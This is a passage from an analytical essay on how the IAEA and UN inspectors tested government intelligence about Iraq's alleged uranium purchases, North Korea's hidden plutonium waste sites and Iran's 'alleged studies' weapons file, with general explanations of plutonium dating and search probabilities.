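- The president's signature was a forgery that people who had seen it described to CNN (2003) as "childlike".

The team then compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government, questioned Iraqi officials and consulted outside experts. It gave its formal finding to the American mission in Vienna on 3 March, 27 days after receiving the documents.

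None of these checks needed secret information. A forger has to get many small facts right, such as who held an office or what a law said, and a checker can test each of them without knowing who supplied the letter. The CIA could have made some of the checks much earlier, because the mistaken Wednesday appeared in one of the three Italian reports, which the agency had received by March 2002. When its analysts got the documents themselves, they sent them to the State Department for translation, and the English versions no longer showed the errors in format and grammar.

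### ElBaradei's report of 7 March

ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations based on them were unfounded. His wider conclusion relied on much more work, which he described in the IAEA update he read to the ministers.

ElBaradei's inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 they had never visited before. In the previous three weeks a team measuring radiation had driven some 2,000 kilometres and surveyed more than 75 facilities. The inspectors found no sign of nuclear work in buildings that satellite images showed had been built or rebuilt since 1998. They traced imported magnets to missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones. None of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge, though ElBaradei thought Iraq probably had the expertise to make ones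 that could. He also accepted Iraq's explanation of the tubes. After three months, he said, the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

American officials quickly stopped defending the documents but took longer to drop the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Four days later the CIA wrote, in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that it did not dispute the finding and that it had warned the inspectors about the reports. Powell said on television that the United States had provided the documents in good faith, adding, "If that information is inaccurate, fine."

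The DIA objected that the IAEA was dismissing the attempted purchases largely because of one set of papers, when the United States had other information it had not shared. That information was weak, consisting of Wilson's report, a fax that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger, and a Navy report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer had seen only bales of cotton in the warehouse, but he had not carried a radiation detector.

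French officials had seemed to offer independent corroboration. In November 2002 they told the State Department they believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 4 March the Americans learned that the French had based this belief on the same documents. The CIA recalled the three original reports in April, and in June its analysts told Tenet that the remaining evidence was not enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

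Although the documents were forged, Iraqis could still have raised the subject of uranium in Niger. Lord Butler's review judged in 2004 that the British claim was well founded, because Britain had other intelligence about the 1999 visit. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence for the claim. According to the *Case Study*, the former head of Iraq's enrichment work said that the visitor, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. The ambassador said the same publicly. Both men had an interest in denying a uranium deal. The only uranium offer the Survey Group could document came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down, citing the sanctions.

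### Three finds

UNMOVIC could check a tip about a site by going there. By 14 February it had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites. UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003) reports that the only prohibited munitions the inspectors had found were a small number of empty chemical ones, which Iraq should have declared and destroyed.

Some of these visits followed leads from intelligence services. Blix said in June 2003 that his teams had gone to "a great many sites" on such leads and found anything at only three, according to Penketh (2003) in the Independent. He listed the three finds in remarks the IAEA published in 2004: a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters, and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. None was a weapon of mass destruction. He also said he was disappointed by the quality of the American and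 British intelligence.

According to the Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, Britain used about 30 pieces of intelligence to suggest 19 sites to UNMOVIC. The inspectors visited seven, examined part of an eighth and searched a ninth with ground-penetrating radar. They had not reached the other ten when the war began.

The nuclear documents were the 2,000 pages from a scientist's home, which Powell had called "dramatic confirmation" of his informants' reports. Iraq replied that it had given the IAEA their contents in 1994, and that the scientist had kept copies of his own reports to support a promotion. ElBaradei told the Council on 14 February that the papers concerned work his agency already knew about. The tip was right about where the papers were, but they were not evidence of a current programme.

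### What the services kept back

Resolution 1441 asked governments to share what they knew, but the United States was slow to start. In early January, about six weeks after inspections resumed, Powell told the Washington Post that the United States had begun providing "significant intelligence" in the previous few days, according to Dawn. Blix's deputy, Demetrius Perricos, found some of the tips useful but told reporters that "some of them are speculations", USA Today reported. The CIA acknowledged in 2004 that it had not told the UN about 21 of the 105 sites it suspected most, although officials had said before the war that the inspectors had information on all of them.

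Iraqi Foreign Minister Naji Sabri replied to Powell's speech in a letter that Aldouri (2003) forwarded to the UN in *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*. Sabri asked why Powell had not told the inspectors about the missile brigade that was supposedly hiding germ warheads, so that they could go and look. Much of the letter is abuse, but this was a good question. One possible answer is that sharing the information could have exposed a source, because few people know where a particular warhead is. An intelligence service can give inspectors a location and nothing else, but then they may not know what to look for.

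The inspectors had their own reasons to keep their distance from intelligence services. UNSCOM, their predecessor in the 1990s, had relied on governments for staff and equipment. From 1996 it eavesdropped on Iraqi security units, with help from several intelligence services, to learn how they moved banned items. In January 1999 American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years without telling UNSCOM.

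Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, often as a pretext for obstructing them, and part of the accusation had become true. Sabri was still making the accusation in 2003, citing admissions by UNSCOM's former head, Rolf Ekéus, and a former American inspector, Scott Ritter. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM's had been experts on loan from governments.

Blix therefore wanted governments to send him tips without his staff gathering information for them in return. This protected the inspectors' independence, but it gave intelligence services less feedback on whether tips were right, which is partly how they judge informants. The lack of feedback does not explain why American analysts held on to claims after inspectors had publicly reported finding nothing, as happened after the search of the warehouse in Curveball's story.

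### Weeks or months

On 27 January, ElBaradei asked the Council to let his agency's work run its natural course, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. On 7 March, Blix estimated that resolving the remaining disarmament questions would take months, rather than weeks or years, the United Nations reported.

Powell had already rejected this on 14 February. "More inspectors? Sorry, not the answer," he told the Council, in a speech printed in USINFO's *Powell Says Iraq Must Not Be Allowed to "String Out" Inspections* (2003). He argued that the resolution was about disarmament, not inspections. If Iraq were serious, he said, documents would be flooding out of its factories and scientists would be waiting outside the inspectors' offices to be interviewed. He thought Iraq was playing for time until the world lost interest.

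No search can prove a negative, and the two sides disagreed about what followed from that. Sabri complained that Washington was demanding that Iraq "prove a negative." Powell concluded from the same difficulty that Iraq had to supply the proof.

Searches that find nothing can still lower the probability that weapons exist. Suppose the odds that Iraq had weapons started at 9 to 1, and that each visit to a suspected site had one chance in ten of finding them if they existed. Each fruitless visit then multiplies the odds by 0.9. After 20 such visits the odds are about even, and after 40 the probability that the weapons exist is about 12 per cent. But if Iraq could usually empty a site before the inspectors arrived, the chance of a find might be only one in a hundred, and after 40 fruitless visits the probability would still be about 86 per cent.

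More time for inspections would therefore have helped only if Iraq did not know in advance where the inspectors were going. Powell said that Iraq was watching and bugging them. Blix reported that his teams gave no notice and got in promptly, and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of their visits beforehand. He was in a better position to judge, though he would have seen little evidence if Iraq had been getting warnings successfully.

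How much inspections could establish also depended on the type of weapon. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves traces, so ElBaradei could tell the Council that intrusive inspections could establish whether a nuclear programme existed even without a state's full cooperation. Blix could not promise as much for germ weapons, which a government can hide in a small building. His last report, in June 2003, listed more than 730 inspections at 411 sites but "little progress" on the missing weapons (Aita, 2003, *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War*). This supports Powell's view that searching alone would not establish what had become of the old stocks. But Blix objected to treating "unaccounted for" as if it meant "existing" (DW, *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*). Pomper and Kerr asked him that June whether he was surprised that American forces had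 found no such weapons. He said he was not, but that he would not have been surprised if they had (*Interview with Hans Blix*).

In remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), one speaker argued that continued inspections would have reached every site the intelligence agencies suspected and found no weapons, making it harder to launch the war. The forecast fits what searchers later found, but it depends on Iraq continuing to cooperate. ElBaradei thought Iraq might have recently become more forthcoming because of growing international pressure, and much of that pressure came from the American army gathering in the Gulf. Keeping the inspectors at work for months would probably have meant keeping the troops there too.

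## North Korea, 1992–1993: satellite photographs backed by the agency's own samples

In Iraq, UN inspectors visited many sites that intelligence services had named and found little. Ten years before Powell's speech, when Hans Blix was head of the IAEA, his staff had examined American claims that North Korea was hiding two stores of waste from making plutonium, and concluded that the claims were probably right. By the time the agency saw the American satellite photographs, its own laboratories had already found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium.

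### One batch of plutonium

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985. The treaty requires a state without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that it is not turning nuclear material into bombs, and gives it eighteen months to bring into force a "safeguards agreement" setting out the checks. North Korea was nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from a history that the agency published. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea sent the agency a list of its nuclear material and plants.

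The list included a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear centre about 100 kilometres north of the capital. Such a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb once chemists separate it from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. North Korea said it had done this only once at its unfinished reprocessing plant, the "Radiochemical Laboratory", in the spring of 1990. It showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a few damaged fuel rods. Its officials also told Blix that they had separated a few grams in the 1970s, using fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor. Neither amount was nearly enough for a weapon.

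### Dating plutonium

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples, and by July 1992 the results contradicted the declaration.

One test showed when the separation had happened. Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and from then on new americium builds up at a known rate:

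americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16. The test needs only this ratio, so a trace of dust is enough.

If North Korea had purified all its plutonium in the spring of 1990, every swipe should have given roughly the same age. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the results instead suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Poor purification in 1990 could have left some americium behind and made the plutonium look older than it was, but could not have made any of it look younger.

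Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Reprocessing does not change the proportions, because isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If the declared plutonium and the declared waste came from the same rods, the proportions should have matched, but they did not. Blix told the Security Council that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more waste and more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

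Neither test could measure how much plutonium was missing, because the ratios are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Albright describes two explanations that the inspectors considered. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have secretly removed more rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms, perhaps enough for a bomb.

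North Korea replied that waste from the 1970s experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had not allowed for differences in how long the fuel had been irradiated. Some American and IAEA officials accepted that this might explain a few of the anomalies. But it could not easily explain the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records to support its account.

North Korea let the inspectors take the swipes although it was not obliged to, according to former agency staff in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. One of them said the North Koreans "didn't know how powerful" the technique was. The agency had learned it in Iraq after the Gulf War, so recently that few outsiders knew what it could detect.

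### Two hidden sites

The waste from separating plutonium is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs special storage. The agency therefore had good reason to look for a waste store.

In September 1992, North Korea had already let agency officials visit two sites at Yongbyon that they suspected were connected with waste. The officials visited the first on 11 September, decided it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and did not pursue it further. At the second, three days later, they saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, with military equipment inside.

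Satellite photographs then showed the agency that its officials had missed the lower storey of a building, having carried no equipment on their visit that could have detected a basement. The agency's public documents attribute the photographs to a "third party", which Fischer identifies as the United States. Earlier photographs showed a two-storey building about 150 metres from the Radiochemical Laboratory. In later ones, soil was piled up around the lower storey. The photographs also showed two trenches between the building and the laboratory, which suggested pipes.

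The photographs also showed an outdoor site with round and square holes in a concrete structure, the usual layout of waste stores that the Soviet Union designed for its research reactors. The agency knew of a very similar store at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Later photographs showed the North Korean site covered with earth, trees and shrubs, and the road to it gone.

These photographs were better evidence than the ones Powell used against Iraq. His Taji exhibit depended on a truck that had innocent uses. At Yongbyon, the analysts identified a permanent structure from pictures taken before North Korea covered it, and compared it with one that inspectors had visited. The concealment was also hard to mistake for routine work, such as an army burying a bunker, because a bunker would not normally have the layout of a Soviet waste store.

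The agency's samples made the photographs much more persuasive. Before the photographs showed where undeclared waste might be, the samples had already indicated that it existed, and they did not come from American intelligence. American laboratories analysed some of them, but so did the agency's own laboratory in Austria. The two kinds of evidence therefore corroborated each other, which Curveball's hundred reports could not do because they all came from one source.

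The claim also named two places that inspectors could visit. Unlike a truck, a basement full of radioactive waste could not easily be removed without leaving traces. Samples could have shown that the Americans were wrong. If the old waste store held only the remains of the 1970s experiment, its contents might even have supported part of North Korea's explanation.

### The Board sees the photographs

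Blix first asked for a visit, which he thought North Korea would accept more easily than a formal demand. In May 1992 the North Koreans had invited agency officials to see any site, declared or not. When the agency asked to return with sampling equipment, North Korea objected that the sites were military. Meetings in Vienna in December and in Pyongyang in January did not change its position.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement let the agency ask for access beyond the usual inspections if it considered the information from North Korea inadequate. The agency had never used this power to seek access to an undeclared site.

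North Korea still refused, and Blix took the dispute to the 22–25 February meeting of the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. In a closed session, his experts explained the inconsistencies and showed the governors the satellite pictures, including images of the waste site before and after it was buried. The former staff recalled that the Board had never had such a presentation about a member state. The experts had examined the photographs and compared them with their own findings before presenting them, whereas Powell's audience heard only from the government making the accusation.

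On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent". It asked Blix to report again within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required three months' notice. Blix replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force during that time, and the Board agreed with him on 18 March.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) based this finding on the refusal of access. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board did not have to decide what was in the basement or whether North Korea had a bomb, because a state that refuses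 an inspection it has agreed to accept breaks its agreement even if the site is empty. Iraq could likewise break Resolution 1441 without having any weapons.

The Security Council's response was weak. On 11 May it voted by thirteen to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It accepted normal inspections at the sites it had declared, but not at the two it had hidden.

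### Whether the agency could use a state's intelligence

North Korea objected to the source of the photographs as well as to the inspection. In January 1993 it told the agency's envoys that they could not base a request on information from a third party. The envoys answered that the agency's own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so the agency could not ignore what it knew about the two sites.

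Under the special inspection clause, the agency could ask for an inspection if North Korea's information, including what inspectors had learned on routine visits, was inadequate. The samples alone gave the agency grounds to say it was, so the agency did not have to prove what the photographs showed. It used the photographs to decide which sites to ask for.

In March North Korea went further and called the intelligence a fabrication by the United States, with which it was still formally at war. It said that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of its enemy, and that the Americans would then demand to inspect one military site after another. Blix replied that military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, but he offered to discuss what arms controllers call managed access, arrangements that would protect military secrets without making the inspection less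 effective.

North Korea's fear of spying was reasonable, since American intelligence later used UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. But the agency had told North Korea that at the military building it wanted only to learn what the spaces under the floor were for. The request was narrow, although North Korea could not be sure it would be the last.

North Korea also complained that Blix had shown the "inconsistencies" to other states without its consent. The safeguards agreement did forbid the agency to pass on what inspectors learned, but made an exception for information that the Board needed. The confidentiality rule was one reason for the closed session.

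North Korea also accused the agency of a double standard for pressing it while ignoring American nuclear bases in South Korea and what the North called Japanese and South Korean moves towards nuclear arms. The treaty did not give the agency a right to inspect American weapons, but the complaint still raised a problem that careful checking of photographs cannot solve. Governments choose which intelligence to pass on, so the United States could report on North Korea and withhold what it knew about its own allies, leaving the agency with nothing to check.

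If the agency refused all intelligence from states, it would be unable to find most hidden sites. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that the agency has little ability to detect them on its own, and that it missed Iraq's bomb programme before 1991 partly because Washington would not share what it knew. The article also argues that the agency's inspections did more than American satellite images to reduce uncertainty about North Korea's nuclear past.

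Fischer called the North Korean case a "useful precedent" for the agency's access to national intelligence, but governments went on arguing about it. Crisis Group quotes Yukiya Amano, a later head of the agency, as saying that it did not take any information "at face value" and assessed everything against its own expertise. A critique in Russia in Global Affairs argues that the agency lacks a procedure for handling such information that its members understand and trust, and that almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance have been based on such information. The complaint about procedure is fair, but the claim about the findings does not fit North Korea well, since the agency's own samples had started the dispute.

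### What nobody has settled

The agency has never inspected either site. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so quickly that inspectors could not choose rods to measure, and they lost their best chance of working out the reactor's history. In June the United States proposed sanctions, which China and Japan resisted. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors, and the agency would have to wait at least five years to see the waste sites. The agreement collapsed in 2002–2003, before the agency could inspect them.

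Commercial satellite images have since lent some support to the American photographs. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) reports that digging at the outdoor site in March 2023 began to uncover a structure similar in design to the Iraqi waste store. It says it was too early to tell what the work was for, and warns that either demolition or new building would make later verification harder. The images are independent evidence that the buried structure existed and had the layout the agency described. They cannot show what was in it, and they do not cover the basement of the other building.

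American intelligence also made a much bigger claim, that North Korea had separated enough plutonium before 1992 for one or possibly two bombs. That claim has not held up as well. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis set out the evidence on both sides in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*. The reactor had stopped for 70 days in 1989, long enough to remove some or all of its fuel. But INR dissented from the estimate, and in 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records that contained no evidence of a large secret batch. Albright, who had published an estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms, said the records were internally consistent and would have been extremely hard to forge. Lewis concluded that the suspicions were reasonable but did not amount to proof, and that the true figure might never be known.

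## Iran since 2005: documents the accused could not examine

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea began with the agency's own samples, before any government showed it a photograph, but its main evidence of weapons work in Iran was a file that a government had supplied. The agency learned of the file in 2005, later called it the "alleged studies" documentation, and spent the next ten years deciding how much of it to believe. Iran called the papers forgeries and complained that it could not have copies of much of the material it was asked to answer.

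The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. They appeared to come from a secret military project called the AMAD Plan under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and most of the work they recorded dated from 2002 and 2003. They covered three subjects:

- The "green salt" project was a process for making uranium salts, to supply an enrichment programme that Iran had not declared.
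- The papers on high explosives dealt with tests and with the development of very fast detonators.
- Project 111 was a set of engineering studies on fitting a new spherical payload into the Shahab 3 ballistic missile. Six groups of engineers had worked through at least 14 designs for the chamber that would hold it.

The detonators mattered because the explosive around an implosion bomb's uranium core has to go off over its whole surface at almost the same instant to squeeze the core evenly. Ordinary detonators are too erratic for this.

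The agency's report attributes the file to a single unnamed "Member State". Press accounts identified it as the United States and traced the papers to a laptop smuggled out of Iran.

The agency had its own reasons to suspect Iran. In 2003 and 2004 it had confirmed that Iran had been experimenting with undeclared nuclear material since the late 1970s or early 1980s. Iran had also admitted dealing with a smuggling network, which had given it fifteen pages on subjects including how to make hemispheres of enriched uranium metal. Iran said it had not asked for the pages. This history made new accusations easier to believe, as Iraq's record had.

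### What Iran saw and how it answered

In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan to resolve their remaining disputes. By February 2008 the agency had settled six of them, which left the file and some related questions. Between February and May it showed Iran some of the material. It had received much of this only in electronic form and did not have permission to hand over copies.

In May 2008 the agency also lacked the evidence to demonstrate to Iran that the uranium project and the missile project were connected. Without that connection, the papers described a chemical process and a warhead of unknown purpose. The agency was later shown documents that established the link, but the 2011 report does not say that Iran ever saw them.

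Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment. The assessment confirmed some names of people, places and organisations, but concentrated on faults in the documents' form and format. It dismissed the accusations as based on "forged" papers and "fabricated" data, argued that anyone could have manipulated electronic files, and called the material on the warhead's firing system "an animation game".

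At a meeting in Tehran that month, Iran did agree that the information about the payload, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapons programme. The two sides largely agreed about what the missile papers meant but disputed whether they were genuine, whereas everyone had accepted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were real and argued about their purpose.

Protecting sources was a good reason to withhold copies. Small differences between copies of a working letter can show which office or computer leaked it, so an Iranian official who could examine the file properly might identify the informant as well as find a wrong reference number.

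After August 2008 Iran stopped discussing the substance of the accusations. In September 2009 its ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that the agency's staff wanted to discuss missiles and explosives with Iranian military officers. He pointed out that the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had promised to stay out of national security matters, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear Agency Demanding Iranian Missile Blueprints* (2009). This was partly evasion, but the agency's job is to account for nuclear material, and even a state without a bomb has missile designs it wants to keep from its enemies.

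Governments on the other side were also dissatisfied, and some told the press that the agency was withholding evidence against Iran. ElBaradei replied in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* that the Board of Governors had received all the relevant information that his staff had critically assessed. He called the allegations "politically motivated and totally baseless". His successor, Yukiya Amano, published the detailed case two years later.

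### How the agency judged the file

The annex to the 2011 report has a section on credibility, the agency's fullest account until then of how it weighed secret material about Iran. The agency's staff met the supplying state several times, questioned it about the forensic tests it had run on the documents, and asked for more information on where the documents had come from. No minister had been able to do this with Powell's evidence, and the American agency that handled Curveball's reports had not thought it was its job.

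The staff then looked for contradictions. The papers recorded research, development and testing over time, with everyday correspondence of the kind a real programme produces. The reports from Project 111 were consistent with one another and with other information about the project. The IAEA responded to the charge of forgery that the material was too extensive and complex for forgery or fabrication to be likely.

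This is a good argument against the idea that somebody invented the whole file, but a weaker one against the possibility that somebody altered a genuine file. A forger who had real engineering papers about a missile could change only the pages needed to make the payload look nuclear. The changes would have to fit the masses, dimensions and detonators recorded by six groups of engineers, which would be difficult, but the number of pages alone does not rule out such a forgery. The report also does not answer Iran's complaints about form and format one by one, although errors of that kind had exposed the Niger forgeries in a few hours.

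The agency next compared the file with material from more than ten other states. They had supplied procurement and financial records, details of individuals' foreign travel, and documents on safety arrangements and on making explosive components. Much of this went well beyond the subjects in the original file. The agency described its sources as independent, but outsiders could not verify this, just as they could not verify the independence of the intelligence services that had all relied on Curveball. The agency was better placed than the Security Council had been to notice a shared source, because it could question each state separately, though the report does not say how thoroughly it did so.

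The procurement evidence was also ambiguous. People associated with the AMAD Plan had bought or tried to buy high-speed switches, high-speed cameras, neutron sources and radiation detectors. Like the Iraqi tubes, these are all dual-use goods, as the agency acknowledged. They were stronger evidence than the tubes because there were several kinds of item, and each would help with a different part of developing a nuclear weapon. Even so, a military explosives laboratory might want cameras and switches without any interest in a bomb.

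The agency's work was most convincing when it could check claims without relying on any government. Member states had told it that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives, and that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Agency staff read his publications, met him, and confirmed by three separate routes that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. His stated purpose was to help Iran make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced by explosions. One of his publications described an explosives chamber, which helped the agency confirm the dimensions of a large steel cylinder at Parchin, a military complex. Commercial satellite images of the site were consistent with what the member states had said.

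An expert on nanodiamonds has ordinary reasons to design such a chamber, so this evidence was more useful for judging whether Iran had one than for judging why it did.

The agency also interviewed people who had taken part in the relevant activities. In 2007, a member of the smuggling network told the agency that the network had given Iran design information for a nuclear explosive. Such people can have their own reasons for talking, and the agency treated his account as a cause for concern rather than as proof.

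To judge what the missile was meant to carry, the agency brought in experts from states that had not supplied the information. They compared six possible payloads: nuclear, chemical, biological, conventional explosive, an electromagnetic pulse device and a satellite. The documents described several detonators, a high-voltage generator and an explosion in the air above the target, but no means of releasing the contents. A test sketch included a shaft 400 metres deep. The experts ruled out every alternative that would also explode in the air. The CIA had weighed the rival explanations of the tubes less carefully. But the experts' answer depended on the documents being genuine, as Iran had pointed out.

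The agency concluded that its information was "overall, credible". It judged that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear explosive, in a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on.

### What changed after Iran answered

Iran and the agency negotiated for nearly two years without result. The agency finally got an answer to its question alongside the nuclear agreement of July 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* says Iran accepted limits on its programme in that agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. On 14 July Iran and the agency also signed a "road-map", under which Iran would send written explanations by 15 August, the agency would reply with questions, and the two would finish their meetings and site visits by 15 October.

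The IAEA issued its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* on 2 December 2015. It kept the core of the earlier case but softened several details because of Iran's explanations, the agency's own checks and information received since 2011.

| Subject | November 2011 | December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detonators | Non-nuclear uses exist but are few | Civilian and conventional military use is growing |
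| Natural uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory | 19.8 kg less than Iran had declared | Within the uncertainty of the measurements |
| Large explosive test in 2003 | In the region of Marivan | At a location called "Marivan", not in that region |
| Neutron source to start the chain reaction | States report that Iran made and tested parts | One indicator is weaker than the agency had thought |
| Bomb design from the smuggling network | Iran may have received an advanced version | No sign of work that can be traced to it |
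| Work after 2003 | Some may still be going on | No credible sign of any after 2009 |

The agency also found that the process in the green salt papers was technically flawed and of low quality compared with what Iran already had in its declared programme. This is consistent with a small military team working apart from the civilian experts, but also with a forger who did not know the chemistry well. The agency did not discuss the second possibility in its final report.

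Member states had also reported that Iran ran computer models of a nuclear explosion. The agency noticed that these studies resembled papers that Iranian scientists had published openly, with matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions. The most obvious explanation is that the same people wrote both, but a forger could also have copied from the published papers, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of authenticity than it might seem. The agency concluded that Iran had done the modelling before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, and called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

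Other parts of the file gained support. Iran confirmed a significant proportion of what the agency knew about the organisations involved, although it denied that they had formed a weapons programme or that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of one. In 2011 the agency reported that Iran would not let it visit the workshops named in the missile papers. In 2015 Iran showed it videos of three and let inspectors into the two that were still in business. Their features and capabilities matched the documents. This shows that whoever wrote the papers knew a good deal about Iranian industry, but it does not prove that the work took place, since Curveball had also named real buildings.

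Iran's answers were often weak. It first listed five accidents to explain why it had needed safer detonators, but the agency found that they did not fit the detonator project or its dates. Iran then listed another six, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. It refused to discuss some of its explosives modelling, saying the work concerned conventional weapons.

The agency concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work. It had received no new information since 2011 on several subjects, including preparations for a nuclear test and the firing system.

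The Board adopted a resolution on the report, World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported.

### The building at Parchin

Parchin was the best chance to test the accusations physically, but the agency reached the relevant building late. Inspectors had visited the complex twice in 2005, after a tip about explosive tests, and found nothing. They had chosen where to look from the satellite images available then, and did not visit the building they later came to believe housed the steel cylinder. The visits were therefore not evidence for or against the cylinder's existence.

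In February 2012 the agency asked to see the right building. Satellite images then showed Iran covering it, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures nearby and scraping the ground over a wide area. When Amano and his deputy entered the building on 20 September 2015, they found no cylinder but saw signs of recent refurbishment and a floor with an unusual cross-section.

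Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The agency analysed samples from it and detected none of the compounds that long-term storage should have left. New satellite images the agency obtained supported earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had stood there in the summer of 2000. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, but two were too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building.

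The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account. This was a fair reading, although the rebuilding weakened the evidence from the missing chemical traces, since it could also have removed them. Iran was responsible for that uncertainty, and the agency judged that the building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. Iran could have said the cylinder was a chamber for making nanodiamonds, an innocent use, but it gave up that defence by insisting that the building had only ever been a store.

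### Whether Iran had a fair hearing

A defender of the agency could say that it had used secret evidence without taking a government's word for it. It made the suppliers answer questions, tested their claims against public sources and physical traces, and took alternative explanations seriously. It was also willing to conclude less than the accusers might have liked. In 2015 it found that Iran had organised work on a bomb and had largely stopped it years before, a conclusion neither side had sought.

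Iran could also answer the allegations without seeing the original documents. It could open its workshops, explain its detonators and make its staff available, and when it did some of this in 2015, the agency revised its views. Iran's duty to explain came from the Security Council, which had ordered it to give the agency access to people, places and documents.

The case against the procedure is that nobody involved had both the documents and a reason to challenge them. The agency could examine the file, but it relied on the governments that had supplied it for future intelligence. Iran had every reason to find flaws but could not examine most of the evidence closely. Some courts that accept secret evidence appoint a lawyer with security clearance to challenge it on behalf of the accused, but the agency had no equivalent. Its critics could at least make specific complaints, such as that it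 had not publicly answered the points about form and format.

The unfairness was also harder on an innocent state than on a guilty one. A government that had done the work would know what the documents referred to and could prepare a cover story for each part, while an innocent one would have to disprove papers without knowing their origin, date or author. Refusing to discuss them looks the same in both cases, so Iran's silence after 2008 was only weak evidence that the file was genuine. Its rebuilding at Parchin was stronger evidence, because an innocent government would have had much less reason to rebuild there after inspectors had asked for access.

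How serious the defect was depends on how governments used the finding. By 2008 the file was good enough to justify asking questions and demanding visits, since a mistake would have meant some inconvenience and loss of secrecy for Iran. On its own, it would have been a poor basis for sanctions or an attack. The agency's findings as a whole never rested on the file alone, but much of the detail about warheads, the most alarming part, did.

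### The archive, the samples and the bombed sites

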